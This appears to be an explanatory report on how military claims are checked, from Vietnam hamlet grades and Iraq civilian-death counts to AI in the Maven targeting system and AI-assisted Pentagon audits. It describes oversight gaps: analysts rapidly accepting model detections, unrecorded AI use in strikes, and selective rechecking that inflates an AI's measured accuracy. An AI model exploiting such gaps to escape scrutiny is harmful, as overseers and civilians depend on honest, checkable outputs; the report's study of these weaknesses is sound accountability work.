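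The likelihoods came from a survey of military officers. Their replies varied widely, and their probabilities often did not add up to one. John Penquite, who designed the system, wrote that he had changed his mind about expertise on Vietnam: "There are no experts." His team discarded the most extreme replies and averaged the rest.

Air force planners used the overall grade as one of several factors in allocating each week's pre-planned bombing missions. They saw only the final grade, so a hamlet that scored 4.49 appeared as a B and one that scored 4.51 as an A, although the two were almost alike. Dell and Querubin treated this rounding as something like an experiment and compared hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it. The share of following months with bombing or shelling near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below, against an average of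 28 per cent. In 1969, when the computer produced grades but nobody sent them to planners, the thresholds made no difference.

Dell and Querubin then estimated the effects of the extra bombing. Going from no strikes to the average number raised the chance that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, and lowered the chance that its government collected taxes by 25 points. Bombing also reduced access to primary schools. By making security worse, it lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely. Planners who watched the grades would have seen dangerous hamlets becoming more dangerous, with no sign that the bombing was a cause.

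Much of this evidence came from the advisers' answers, including the records of which hamlets had been bombed. Advisers who knew about a strike might have judged the hamlet more harshly afterwards. Dell and Querubin therefore turned to military records of attacks and a series of opinion surveys, both collected by other people. For the surveys, Vietnamese interviewers questioned 15 randomly chosen people in each of six randomly chosen hamlets per province every month from March 1970 to December 1972. Both sources showed a similar pattern, although for some questions few of the surveyed hamlets lay near a threshold.

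The computer had never saved the unrounded scores, so the researchers had to recalculate them from the individual answers. Those answers survived on magnetic tape because lawyers had subpoenaed the tapes for a lawsuit involving IBM. The tables of likelihoods turned up in an uncatalogued collection at Fort McNair in Washington. Some months of the opinion surveys are lost. Other studies have also used the archive, including *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009), which examined where each side killed civilians.

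### Central Command's intelligence on Islamic State

In 2015 two people complained that the assessments of US Central Command had changed on their way up to its leaders. The command was helping Iraqi forces fight Islamic State, which had seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. The first complainant, who worked in the command's intelligence directorate, wrote in May 2015 that senior officials had made many small daily changes to impose a "false narrative" in which the Iraqis were performing well and Islamic State was struggling. The second alleged that two senior officials routinely rewrote and suppressed reports to fit a preconceived story.

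The Pentagon's inspector general published the results of the investigation as *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017). Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general, summarised them for a House subcommittee in a similarly titled statement that year. More than 30 staff interviewed 120 witnesses under oath, collected 15 terabytes of data, and reviewed more than 425,000 documents. They also compared a random sample of 140 finished intelligence products with their first drafts, edit by edit, to see whether the changes favoured one side.

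Fine told the subcommittee that his office had not substantiated the most serious allegation, that officials had falsified intelligence. It also found no systematic or intentional distortion, and no improper delay or suppression. But almost half of the analysts who gave an opinion in interviews believed that their leaders were skewing intelligence in some way, for example by demanding more proof for bad news. Fine called this very troubling, and his office made 28 recommendations for managing the directorate better.

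Over the whole period, from May 2014 to September 2015, the edits in the sample did not lean towards either side by a statistically significant amount. Between October 2014 and January 2015, however, more edits made Islamic State look weaker and fewer made it look stronger. In a harsher interim report in 2016, a House Joint Task Force had found that changes in structure and management led to intelligence products inconsistent with the judgements of many senior career analysts. Both findings could be right, since a reorganisation can push out the analysts' view without anyone meaning to mislead.

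Comparing drafts could show what editors had changed, but not whether the final product was accurate. It also could not catch analysts who softened their first drafts because they expected an argument. In one case, later events provided a rough check. Several analysts recommended raising the warning level for Iraq in May 2014, but leaders did not raise it until after Mosul had fallen. Fine judged the delay a reasonable decision made in good faith, though events proved the analysts right within weeks.

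### The inspector general for Afghanistan

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, or SIGAR, in 2008 to oversee spending that eventually reached about $145 billion. Unlike GAO in the Gulf War, SIGAR reported during the war, in quarterly assessments.

One indicator in these assessments, much like the hamlet grades, was the American-led military command's estimate of the share of Afghan districts that the government controlled or influenced. That share was falling while officials spoke of progress. In January 2018 SIGAR disclosed that the Pentagon had told it not to publish the latest figures, although they were unclassified. The military said this was a mistake and released them. In 2019 the command stopped assessing districts, saying the results were of little use to its commander, which left SIGAR with no new district figures to audit.

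The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) described a fragility that had been "concealed by years of confident assertions of progress". According to Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* (2025), officials had largely ignored SIGAR's warnings about waste, fraud and a Taliban resurgence.

The 2025 defence authorisation act required this last audit and, as Lawfare noted, ordered the office to close. The office shut on 31 January 2026, and its website is no longer active. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, has posted the final report and a collection of interviews to keep them available.

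### Counting civilian deaths in Iraq

By late 2017 the coalition fighting Islamic State had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. Azmat Khan, an investigative journalist, and Anand Gopal, a reporter and academic, tested that rate on the ground and published their findings in *The Uncounted* in the New York Times Magazine. They discussed the article on Democracy Now! (2017).

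Between April 2016 and June 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombed sites in northern Iraq and the base in Qatar where the coalition made decisions about strikes, according to Common Dreams (2017). In Mosul they went door to door, as Khan described in NPR's *'New York Times' Reporter On The Investigation Into U.S. Airstrikes In Iraq* (2017). They investigated 103 strikes in their sample area, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. One in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition reported.

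The coalition's rate would predict fewer than one strike that killed civilians among the 103, but Khan and Gopal found about 20. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The choice of area could explain part of it, since people lived near the visited sites and strikes on empty desert would kill fewer civilians. One in five is therefore not a reliable estimate for all 14,000 strikes. But this one area had more than a fifth as many deadly strikes as the coalition had acknowledged in all of Iraq, so the official count was far too low even if the area was unusual.

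Their article also suggested why. The coalition opened an inquiry when it noticed something irregular about a mission or received an allegation. If a strike looked normal from the air and its survivors did not know how to complain, there would be no inquiry. This is verification bias, which arises when a system's own output determines which of its results anyone checks. Khan and Gopal avoided it by investigating strikes whether or not anyone had flagged them.

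### Conditions for a working check

These checks worked when someone had kept the raw records, the investigators had a right to see them and did not work for the people they were checking, and someone was willing to disagree with the official account.

The records have to include the working material as well as the totals. If the F-117 wing had saved only its total of 1,677, GAO could not have audited it. Dell and Querubin needed every adviser's answers because the printed grades did not show which hamlets were near a threshold. Records also disappear for ordinary reasons, as the wing's tapes did when someone recorded over them.

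Investigators usually got access through the law, which let the inspector general collect Central Command's emails and drafts. American law does not oblige allies to cooperate, and the British government refused to let GAO interview its pilots. Khan and Gopal had no comparable power to obtain the military's files. They needed to reach the bombed places and talk to the people who lived there.

The separation was often incomplete. Simulmatics had no part in running the hamlet system, but the army paid for its study and kept it from the public until October 1973, months after American forces had left Vietnam. In 2025, inspectors general were dismissed despite statutory protection.

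The Central Command investigation would not have happened without the two complainants, because a finished intelligence report doesn't show what an editor removed. A much quieter objection came from an analyst in the F-117 wing, who typed "Hit on wrong bunker" next to a credited hit, where GAO's auditors could find it years later.

Several of the checks came too late to affect the decisions they concerned. Dell and Querubin published more than 40 years after the bombing they studied. GAO reported after both the war and the 1993 weapons review, although its findings could still inform later purchases. Fine reported 20 months after the first complaint, while the campaign against Islamic State was still under way, so his recommendations could improve future assessments but not those of 2014 and 2015. Khan and Gopal's article came out more than three years into the air war. It could correct the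 count, but the strikes they had investigated were long over.

Two checks came early enough to act on but had little effect. SIGAR warned officials for years while they could still have changed course. The hamlet study reached the army in May 1968, and the command replaced the letter grades, but the new system still relied on answers from American advisers.

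## What AI does between the sensor and the after-action record

GAO could recheck the F-117's hits because the wing's analysts had logged them one by one. Much of this kind of work now runs through the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir, a data analytics company, builds and the US government owns. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that nobody had time to watch. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, its three main functions are now generating targets, matching weapons to them, and assessing the damage after a strike.

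### From sensors to boxes on a screen

In 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) and a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven combines drone video, satellite photographs, radar, intercepted communications, documents and other data. Officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

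The user sees all this as layers on a single map, but nobody could look at all the raw data underneath. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. CSIS does not mention how long the military keeps the raw data. Neither does *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, submitted to a House subcommittee in May.

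Computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures search the images for objects such as missile launchers, radars and ships. The screen shows a yellow box around each object they find. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that commanders, who used to wait hours for new satellite images, now get them within minutes with the detections already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

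The XVIII Airborne Corps did more than any other army formation to develop Maven for targeting. In the US Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, one of the corps's targeting officers explains that analysts accept or reject the boxed detections, and that their answers help to improve the model. Analysts can do this very quickly. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, one officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

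An analyst who opens a marked image starts from the model's detections. He can reject a false box, but nothing prompts him to search for an object that the model missed. The models do sometimes find what people miss, as in an early raid when one detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But the early detections were wrong more than half the time. US officials later told Bloomberg that accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in some conditions. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) identifies those conditions as desert terrain like that of western Iraq. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems.

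Developers need both the image and the analyst's verdict to improve a model, so somebody must be keeping some of the imagery, though the military may not keep the images behind every strike.

### From boxes to target lists

Fusion combines sources, so a radar signal, an intercepted call and a box on a photograph can all support a single entry on the map. Before Maven, staff collected this information from eight or nine systems, and sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

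The platform saves staff a lot of time, but they now see the combined picture first. Before, they saw each source separately and could notice when two disagreed. CSIS describes users moving easily between sensor types inside the platform, so someone with enough time can still look at the sources one by one.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, add another layer of processing. They can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, a former Maven technology chief told Manson. Accounts differ on how much Anthropic's Claude did during the war with Iran. A source familiar with its military use told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still drove the targeting. Defense One likewise describes it as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together. But The Independent reported that Claude analysed the combined data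 to recommend targets and the type of force to use. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says commanders could use Maven and Claude together to generate target lists ranked by importance. These accounts could all be true if Claude presented lists that other models had produced. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers, so different language models may have processed the data for strikes a few months apart.

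In the XVIII Airborne Corps, detections go to a part of Maven called Target Workbench, where staff check them against criteria the commander approved in advance. Maven then proposes aircraft or artillery for each target and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack from the same screen. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

People deciding on targets may have little time for each one. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped that units would eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If only 20 people made those decisions, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's attention.

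A later reviewer would want to know what was on the screen when someone approved a target, including the warnings and alternatives. CSIS describes the screen in detail but does not say whether Maven saves its contents at the moment of approval.

### From the strike to the next target list

After ordering a strike, the user can watch its effects in Maven through drone and satellite feeds. In Probasco's 2024 account, Maven passes work from the analysts who find a target to the unit that fires on it, and then to analysts who assess the damage. It can also store their assessments.

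By 2026 the software was doing more of the analysis. According to The Decoder, a technology news site summarising a Wall Street Journal report, AI processes images, radar, heat signatures and chemical measurements together and produces a list of possible conclusions about the damage. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also lists post-strike assessment among the tasks that AI supports or performs. These accounts document AI drafting assessments, but they do not establish that it issues final verdicts without a person.

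Combining sensors in this way addresses a weakness that Diehl and Sloan saw in Korea, the heavy reliance on imagery. Heat or chemical traces may reveal burning fuel where a photograph shows only smoke. But a person who receives a list of conclusions doesn't see the evidence behind them, and would have to go back to the sensor data to test them. Several military officials told the Journal they worried about colleagues relying too much on such output, an attitude they summed up as "The computer said to do this."

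Maven can store the finished assessment, but the public accounts do not mention whether it also keeps the sensor data. If it keeps only the assessment, a later auditor will have nothing to test it against.

The assessments then feed the next round of attacks. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. To assess every one in that time, staff would have had to complete about 340 assessments a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Speed has military value because it gives the enemy less time to repair or move equipment.

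It also means that a wrong assessment can shape the next attack before anyone has reviewed it. If Maven records an intact launcher as destroyed, the launcher will presumably drop off the list. A destroyed launcher recorded as intact will stay on the list and probably be checked or bombed again. Heidy Khlaaf is chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI. In an interview about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she describes such systems in general as chains of algorithms, each with its own flaws, whose outputs feed into one another.

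### One platform in place of many

All US combatant commands, which run operations by region or function, now use Maven. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Stanley counted over 50,000 a year later. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its units, including the reserves. Until then, only selected units could use it, over a secret network.

NATO has its own version of Maven, which reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The alliance runs the system on its own servers with its own data, and the system supports models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

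Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. US European Command has used it to build a replacement for its previous operational map, and the Pentagon wants its central repository, the War Data Platform, to be the "single source of truth" for military operations and intelligence. Having fewer systems should reduce the number of incompatible formats, but it also leaves an officer who doubts Maven with fewer other systems to check it against.

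Since 7 July 2026, Marine units have had to file situation reports, their regular updates to higher headquarters, in a Maven application called ODIN. They enter structured data instead of writing a narrative, and AI tools combine the entries on a dashboard, according to Terrill's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026).

The US Marine Corps order *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) moves only situation reports and some other operational reporting to the new system, although Terrill reported that ODIN would also replace the manual process for after-action reviews. Active units must still send after-action reports to the corps's training command within 30 days, and all units must submit chronologies of their activities to its history division. These written records therefore remain separate from Maven, but the units will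 probably consult it while writing them.

Structured entries are easier to search and compare than prose, but an officer can record a doubt such as the F-117 analyst's "Hit on wrong bunker" only if the form has a space for it.

### A strike without a record of the algorithm

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US troops in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets.

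One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a two-line letter of condolence, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

The newspaper investigated the death with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) includes Central Command's answers. Asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. In another article, The Independent reported this as the command saying it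 "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

An investigation that finds no indication of AI is much less reassuring if the file does not record whether analysts used it. Airwars reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concluded that the military was not keeping records of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike.

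That may go too far, because the spokesperson may not have had access to another office's records. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported remains classified, so somebody may be able to count them.

Without a record of how AI was used in each strike, a flaw found later would be hard to trace. If developers discovered that one version of a detector had mistaken farm trucks for rocket launchers in low sunlight, no one would know which strikes had used that version and needed to be re-examined. Investigators also could not compare how often strikes with and without AI killed civilians. For an individual death, they could not distinguish a model's mistake from an error caused by an outdated map or a hurried analyst.

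A strike in Syria shows how long such a gap can last. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm labourers on their way home and severely wounded their friend and fellow labourer Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so earlier reporters had no reason to ask about an algorithm. Maven has also been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

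Recording the use of AI is technically feasible. By June 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with imagery and maps, was putting the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on intelligence products that no person had handled. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, software fills in the label automatically, and the label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. The practice became public more than a year after the strike in al-Qaim. It remains unclear whether such labels on detections are kept in the records of strikes.

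### How selective checking hides errors

Even a complete record of where the military used AI would not show how often the AI was right. Measuring that requires comparing its assessments with better evidence, and choosing which cases to check can introduce the verification bias that Khan and Gopal avoided in Iraq.

Take an invented example in which a force strikes 1,000 targets and destroys 600 of them. Its AI system assesses every target:

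| AI's verdict | Really destroyed | Really not destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 590 | 210 | 800 |
| Not destroyed | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Analysts have time to recheck only some of the targets, and they choose the 200 that the AI called "not destroyed". This is sensible for planning the next attack, because these targets may need another bomb. They find that the AI was right about 190 of the 200, and report that it is 95 per cent accurate.

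The AI's real accuracy is 78 per cent, since it was right about 780 (590 + 190) of the 1,000 targets. Of the 800 it called "destroyed", it was right about only 74 per cent. Nobody checked those 800, so the 210 false kills were missed. Based on the analysts' 200 checks alone, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19 per cent, if all the other verdicts were wrong, to 99 per cent, if they were all right.

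The rechecking makes the total less accurate. The analysts correct the labels of the ten targets that the AI had wrongly called "not destroyed", so the official count of destroyed targets rises from 800 to 810, while the true number is still 600. Each correction is accurate, but the corrections can only increase the count.

Some false kills would come to light anyway, for instance when a launcher the force had counted as destroyed fired a missile. But if a vehicle wrongly counted as destroyed drove away and the AI detected it somewhere else, it would look like a new target. Destroying it there would add a second kill for the same vehicle unless somebody matched the two records.

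Selective checking can also hide objects the model missed. Analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps accept or reject objects that the model has found, so their answers can reveal false alarms but not the launchers it failed to mark. In an exercise, the organisers can count what the model missed because they know where they parked the equipment, but analysts don't have that information for enemy territory.

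### Training on unchecked labels

Developers could carry the error forward by training the next model on these 1,000 cases. The training data would label 810 targets "destroyed" and 190 "not destroyed". All 190 "not destroyed" labels would be correct, but 210 of the targets labeled "destroyed" would be intact.

A model that learned to label targets exactly this way would fix ten of its predecessor's mistakes and repeat the other 210. On another 1,000 strikes like these, its real accuracy would be 79 per cent, but it would score 100 per cent if the developers tested it against labels produced in the same way. Measured accuracy would have risen from 95 to 100 per cent, while real accuracy would have improved by only one point.

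More data of the same kind would not fix this if the mistakes had a common cause. For example, if the first model took scorched earth beside a vehicle as a sign that the vehicle was destroyed, every new batch of labels could repeat that mistake. Random mistakes can average out in training, but only if fewer than half of the targets that look intact have the wrong label. In the example, 210 of the 400 intact targets are mislabeled.

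There is no public evidence that the military trains its damage-assessment models in this way. The corps's account describes a related practice for object detection, in which analysts' verdicts on the model's output help shape later models. A person has at least seen the labels this produces, though the quote "Accept. Accept. Accept." suggests that the check can be slight.

### What the Pentagon has not disclosed

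The most important unpublished figure is how many damage assessments people recheck. There is also no public information on how staff choose which ones to recheck, whether they return to the raw sensor data, or how often they overturn the AI's conclusion. The requirement that people select every target covers the decision to attack, not the damage assessment afterwards. RUSI's analysts found it unclear how much human oversight the AI functions had in the war with Iran.

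The military has a good reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew that a detector failed in snow or mistook a certain decoy for a tank would exploit it. The number of rechecks and the way staff chose the cases to recheck would be much less useful to an enemy. Without that information, an outsider who heard that Maven's damage assessments were 95 per cent accurate could not tell whether the real figure was closer to 78.

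## Audits that use the same data platforms and AI tools

An auditor with access to the military's files could find out how often people overturn Maven's damage assessments, much as GAO tested the F-117's hits by comparing separately kept records. The Pentagon's auditors now draw more of their evidence from one central repository, and AI helps to gather and test it. The best-documented example is the annual financial audit of the department, which runs the database itself. That audit covers money and property, not the results of air strikes.

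### A new way to audit the accounts

The Pentagon has undergone a full financial audit every year since 2018 and has never passed. For fiscal year 2025, its Office of Inspector General (DoW OIG) issued an eighth consecutive disclaimer, which means auditors lacked the evidence to judge whether the department's accounts present its finances fairly. DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) lists 26 "material weaknesses", which are flaws serious enough to let large errors go undetected. Auditors sent the department and its branches 2,485 notices of specific problems that year, and 1,911 of them repeated notices from earlier years.

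Auditors can check accounts like these in two ways. They can test internal controls, the routines that prevent or catch mistakes, such as a rule that a second clerk must sign for every delivery. If the rule works, the auditors can inspect fewer deliveries themselves. They can also do substantive testing, which means examining the transactions, balances and documents directly and counting physical objects. This takes far more work, but it is possible even where the controls have failed.

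In early 2026 Pentagon officials announced that they would move to substantive testing. Asif Khan, a director at GAO, compared the old and new approaches for a House subcommittee on 13 May in *DOD Financial Management* (2026). Previously, each part of the department tried to fix its own controls so that auditors could rely on them. Under the new plan, the department coordinates the work centrally and focuses on finding evidence for the largest items in the accounts. Auditors test large samples by hand and use AI tools as needed.

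DoW OIG adopted the approach for the 2026 audit but described it as management's decision. Audited organisations do not usually choose their auditors' method, but these auditors had good reasons of their own to accept it. Auditing standards do not require them to rely on controls, and the Pentagon's controls were too weak to rely on. Still, the department has a large stake in the result, because the law requires it to obtain a clean opinion by the end of 2028, and a senior official has said that Congress will otherwise take away significant amounts of money.

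### The case for more AI

That official was Tom Harker, the department's deputy chief financial officer, who explained the plan at a technology conference in May 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to lean on AI to achieve audit goals* (2026), Harker called substantive testing "onerous, painful" because staff have to find the paperwork for every item in a large sample. The department is deploying software that searches its databases for these documents, picks out details such as the price, invoice date and procurement number, and assembles them into a package. The auditors then run their own AI tools on it.

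Harker also wants every financial, personnel and logistics system to feed data into Advana, the department's central repository. AI could then test every transaction instead of a sample. He said it could deliver overnight what used to take four to six months.

Testing everything has an advantage when errors are rare. Suppose one of 100,000 payments is fraudulent. A random sample of 500 has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including it, while a tool that examines all 100,000 will at least check it. Jules Hurst, the chief financial officer, said that passing the audit is "ultimately a time problem".

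But even a complete test of the records doesn't show whether they match what physically exists. A warehouse's books might list 9,000 spare parts, 500 of which no longer exist, while its shelves hold another 1,500 parts that nobody entered. An AI tool could match all 9,000 entries to genuine invoices and report no errors. An auditor who picked entries from the books and looked for the parts would find about one in 18 missing. To discover the unrecorded parts, the auditor would have to start from the shelves and look for each part in the books.

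The Department of War's Office of Inspector General found that the department had never entered some of the F-35 fighter programme's assets in its property system, and had still not determined the value of the programme's spare parts and equipment. An AI tool that read only that system could not have found the missing assets.

The new approach also includes physical checks. DoW OIG expected auditors to visit all significant military installations in 2026 to count inventory, verify its location and condition, and inspect tanks, missiles and buildings in person. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), which summarises a department release, reports that more than 300 auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency are also validating inventories in warehouses around the world. These checks resemble the ground surveys in Kosovo, except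 that the auditors can visit the sites while the equipment is still there. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so its counts provide a different kind of evidence but are not institutionally independent.

In the November 2026 results, the department as a whole failed for the ninth time, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), but 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 a year earlier. Hurst said that clean opinions covered most of the department's assets for the first time. The share was 56 per cent, but the department explained in its release that its figures included some clean opinions that auditors were not due to issue until January and February 2027.

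Officials drew the audit's samples from 61 core systems in the War Data Platform, Advana's successor, to avoid the department's oldest financial systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code. Even a well-drawn sample can represent only the transactions that reached those 61 systems, so auditors still need a complete list of transactions from another source.

### The questions GAO raised

Asif Khan called the renewed effort encouraging but asked how anyone would monitor whether the department was correcting the problems auditors had found, and how it would deal with its weak computer systems and the risk of fraud. He also questioned whether the department would have enough trained staff and whether it could keep a clean opinion after 2028.

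His most specific warning was that the department would not prioritize fixing its key internal controls for at least two years. A clean opinion based on substantive testing shows that the auditors found enough evidence for that year's figures, but not that the department's own controls would catch the next year's mistakes. The Marine Corps received a clean opinion for 2023 and has kept it despite several material weaknesses.

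This difference matters more for operational data than for annual accounts. An accountant can wait until the end of the year for auditors to correct a balance, but a logistics officer who uses the same repository every day needs controls that catch errors as the data come in.

According to the House Oversight Committee's summary of the hearing, GAO said the old approach had seemed unlikely to meet the 2028 deadline, but that it had not assessed whether the new one was more likely to succeed. DoW OIG thought substantive testing could produce a clean opinion but warned that the department would need better controls to sustain one.

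According to Hurst, the department no longer relies solely on its inspector general for the department-wide audit and has funded an independent accounting firm, as other large departments do. The firm's own staff and methods should help, but it will still depend on the evidence the department gives it. Mansfield (2026), the deputy inspector general for audit, told Congress that "management owns the data" and "the auditors evaluate the data", and that auditors cannot fix information that is missing or unreliable.

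This division of labour is normal in auditing. AI adds a possible weak point because the department's software now selects and reads the documents before the auditors see them. If it misreads an invoice date and the auditors' tool tests only the extracted date, both will use the wrong date. An auditor who opens the original invoice can still catch the error. The public accounts do not specify how often auditors do so, or whether their tools use the same underlying models as the department's. If the models are the same, both sets of tools may tend to make errors on the same cases.

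### What the central repository takes in

In 2017 Congress ordered the department to build a central data repository, which became Advana (short for "advancing analytics"). By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes of data. It standardises data from 437 other systems and sorts them by function, including finance, logistics and military readiness. Military and civilian officials can search the combined data and analyse them with AI tools.

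Only 50 of the 437 systems are financial. DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), published on 7 May, examined the connections to the other 387. The auditors tested whether the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the repository, had safeguards to make sure that data arrived accurately and completely. They found several missing:

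- The office had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the 387 systems when it connected them. These agreements set out who must correct errors.
- It had no validation checks to make sure that Advana received accurate and complete data.
- It did not notify the owners of a source system when a transfer went wrong.
- It had given 26 of 29 privileged users special access without accurate and complete request forms.

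A validation check can be simple. If a supply system sends 10,000 records and only 9,400 arrive, a program that compares the two counts will raise an alarm. Without this check, an analyst might see a parts shortage that does not exist, and the supply system's owner would not know that records were missing.

Officials told the auditors they had not thought the federal security standards applied to all the source systems, and that staff shortages and high turnover had also contributed. The Global Decision Support System, one of the three systems the auditors studied closely, had been sending data to Advana for almost three years before the two sides signed an agreement.

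The department agreed to two of the auditors' 12 recommendations and did not agree with, or did not fully address, the other ten. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the office plans to use fewer data-sharing agreements over the next two years and keep them only for unusual arrangements. That may be reasonable if standard rules replace them, but those rules would still need validation checks to show whether the data had arrived.

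Missing safeguards do not prove that the data were wrong. The auditors warned that leaders could make misinformed decisions, but senior leaders' staff had identified only limited examples of leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. Those examples did involve important matters, including munitions and how long it takes to refill stocks.

### What the clean opinion covers

Later in 2026 the Department of War reported a much better result for Advana's successor, the War Data Platform, which had received a clean "SOC 1 Type 2" opinion for the period from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. In a SOC 1 examination, independent accountants test an organisation's controls over data that its customers use in their financial statements. "Type 2" means that they tested both the design of the controls and whether the controls worked throughout the period.

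The opinion lets auditors of many parts of the Pentagon rely on the platform's tested controls without repeating the tests. However, it covers only controls over financial reporting, so it does not contradict the inspector general's finding about the 387 non-financial systems or show that the department has since corrected those weaknesses. Harker's comment that "reliable data is the bedrock of financial accountability" is true of the financial data, but the opinion does not guarantee the platform's data on readiness, logistics or operations.

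Even complete controls on data transfers would show only that a record reached the platform unchanged, not that it was true when someone entered it.

The public has fairly little other information about how well the repository works. DefenseScoop reported in March 2026 that the department's 2025 financial report was the first to leave out Advana since the platform's creation. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said that what such a report omits is "just as important" as what it includes. The omission came just before a major reorganisation, which could explain it, but readers no longer had the performance information that earlier reports provided.

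### How much operations and audits share

MeriTalk describes a 2026 reorganisation, directed by Hegseth, that was meant to separate Advana's financial functions from a new War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence. Harker said the comptroller's office, which prepares the accounts, was regaining control of the financial part after four or five years.

The separation seems to be more administrative than technical. In November the department said it was centralising financial data "in the War Data Platform using Advana for Financial Management". The audit's samples came from systems in the same platform, which is also meant to serve operations and intelligence. This does not mean that auditors and targeting staff can see the same files, since large platforms usually restrict users to particular data. The public evidence on how much the two sides share is as follows:

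| Possible overlap | What is publicly documented |
|---|---|
| Repository | The War Data Platform serves both military operations and the financial audit |
| Suppliers | Palantir built Maven, and the department also uses its tools for audit work |
| Language models | The department uses xAI's tools for audit work and has cleared its model Grok for classified systems |
| Damage assessments | No public evidence that financial auditors use them |
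| Same model for both tasks | No public evidence that one model both drafts damage assessments and tests accounts |

Toh and Ayoub (2026) reported in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that Grok had been cleared for classified use. They also questioned whether the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to monitor privately owned systems. If the department lacks such data, its auditors will probably struggle to get them too.

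Because of the documented overlap, a single failure, such as a software fault at Palantir or a batch of records that never reached the platform, could affect both the financial audit and the damage assessments. The overlap is not evidence that an error in a damage assessment would pass through the audit, because the audit does not test damage assessments.

The two kinds of record overlap on munitions, because commanders and accountants both need to know how far the stock of missiles falls when crews fire them. An auditor who counted the missiles left at a base could discover that the records overstated the stock. This would be a valuable check on the ammunition records, but it would not show what the missing missiles had hit.

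### AI-written reports to Congress

Congress also learns about the military from reports that the law requires the department to submit. There were about 500 such requirements in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he could load all the papers on a subject into an AI tool and have it draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200.

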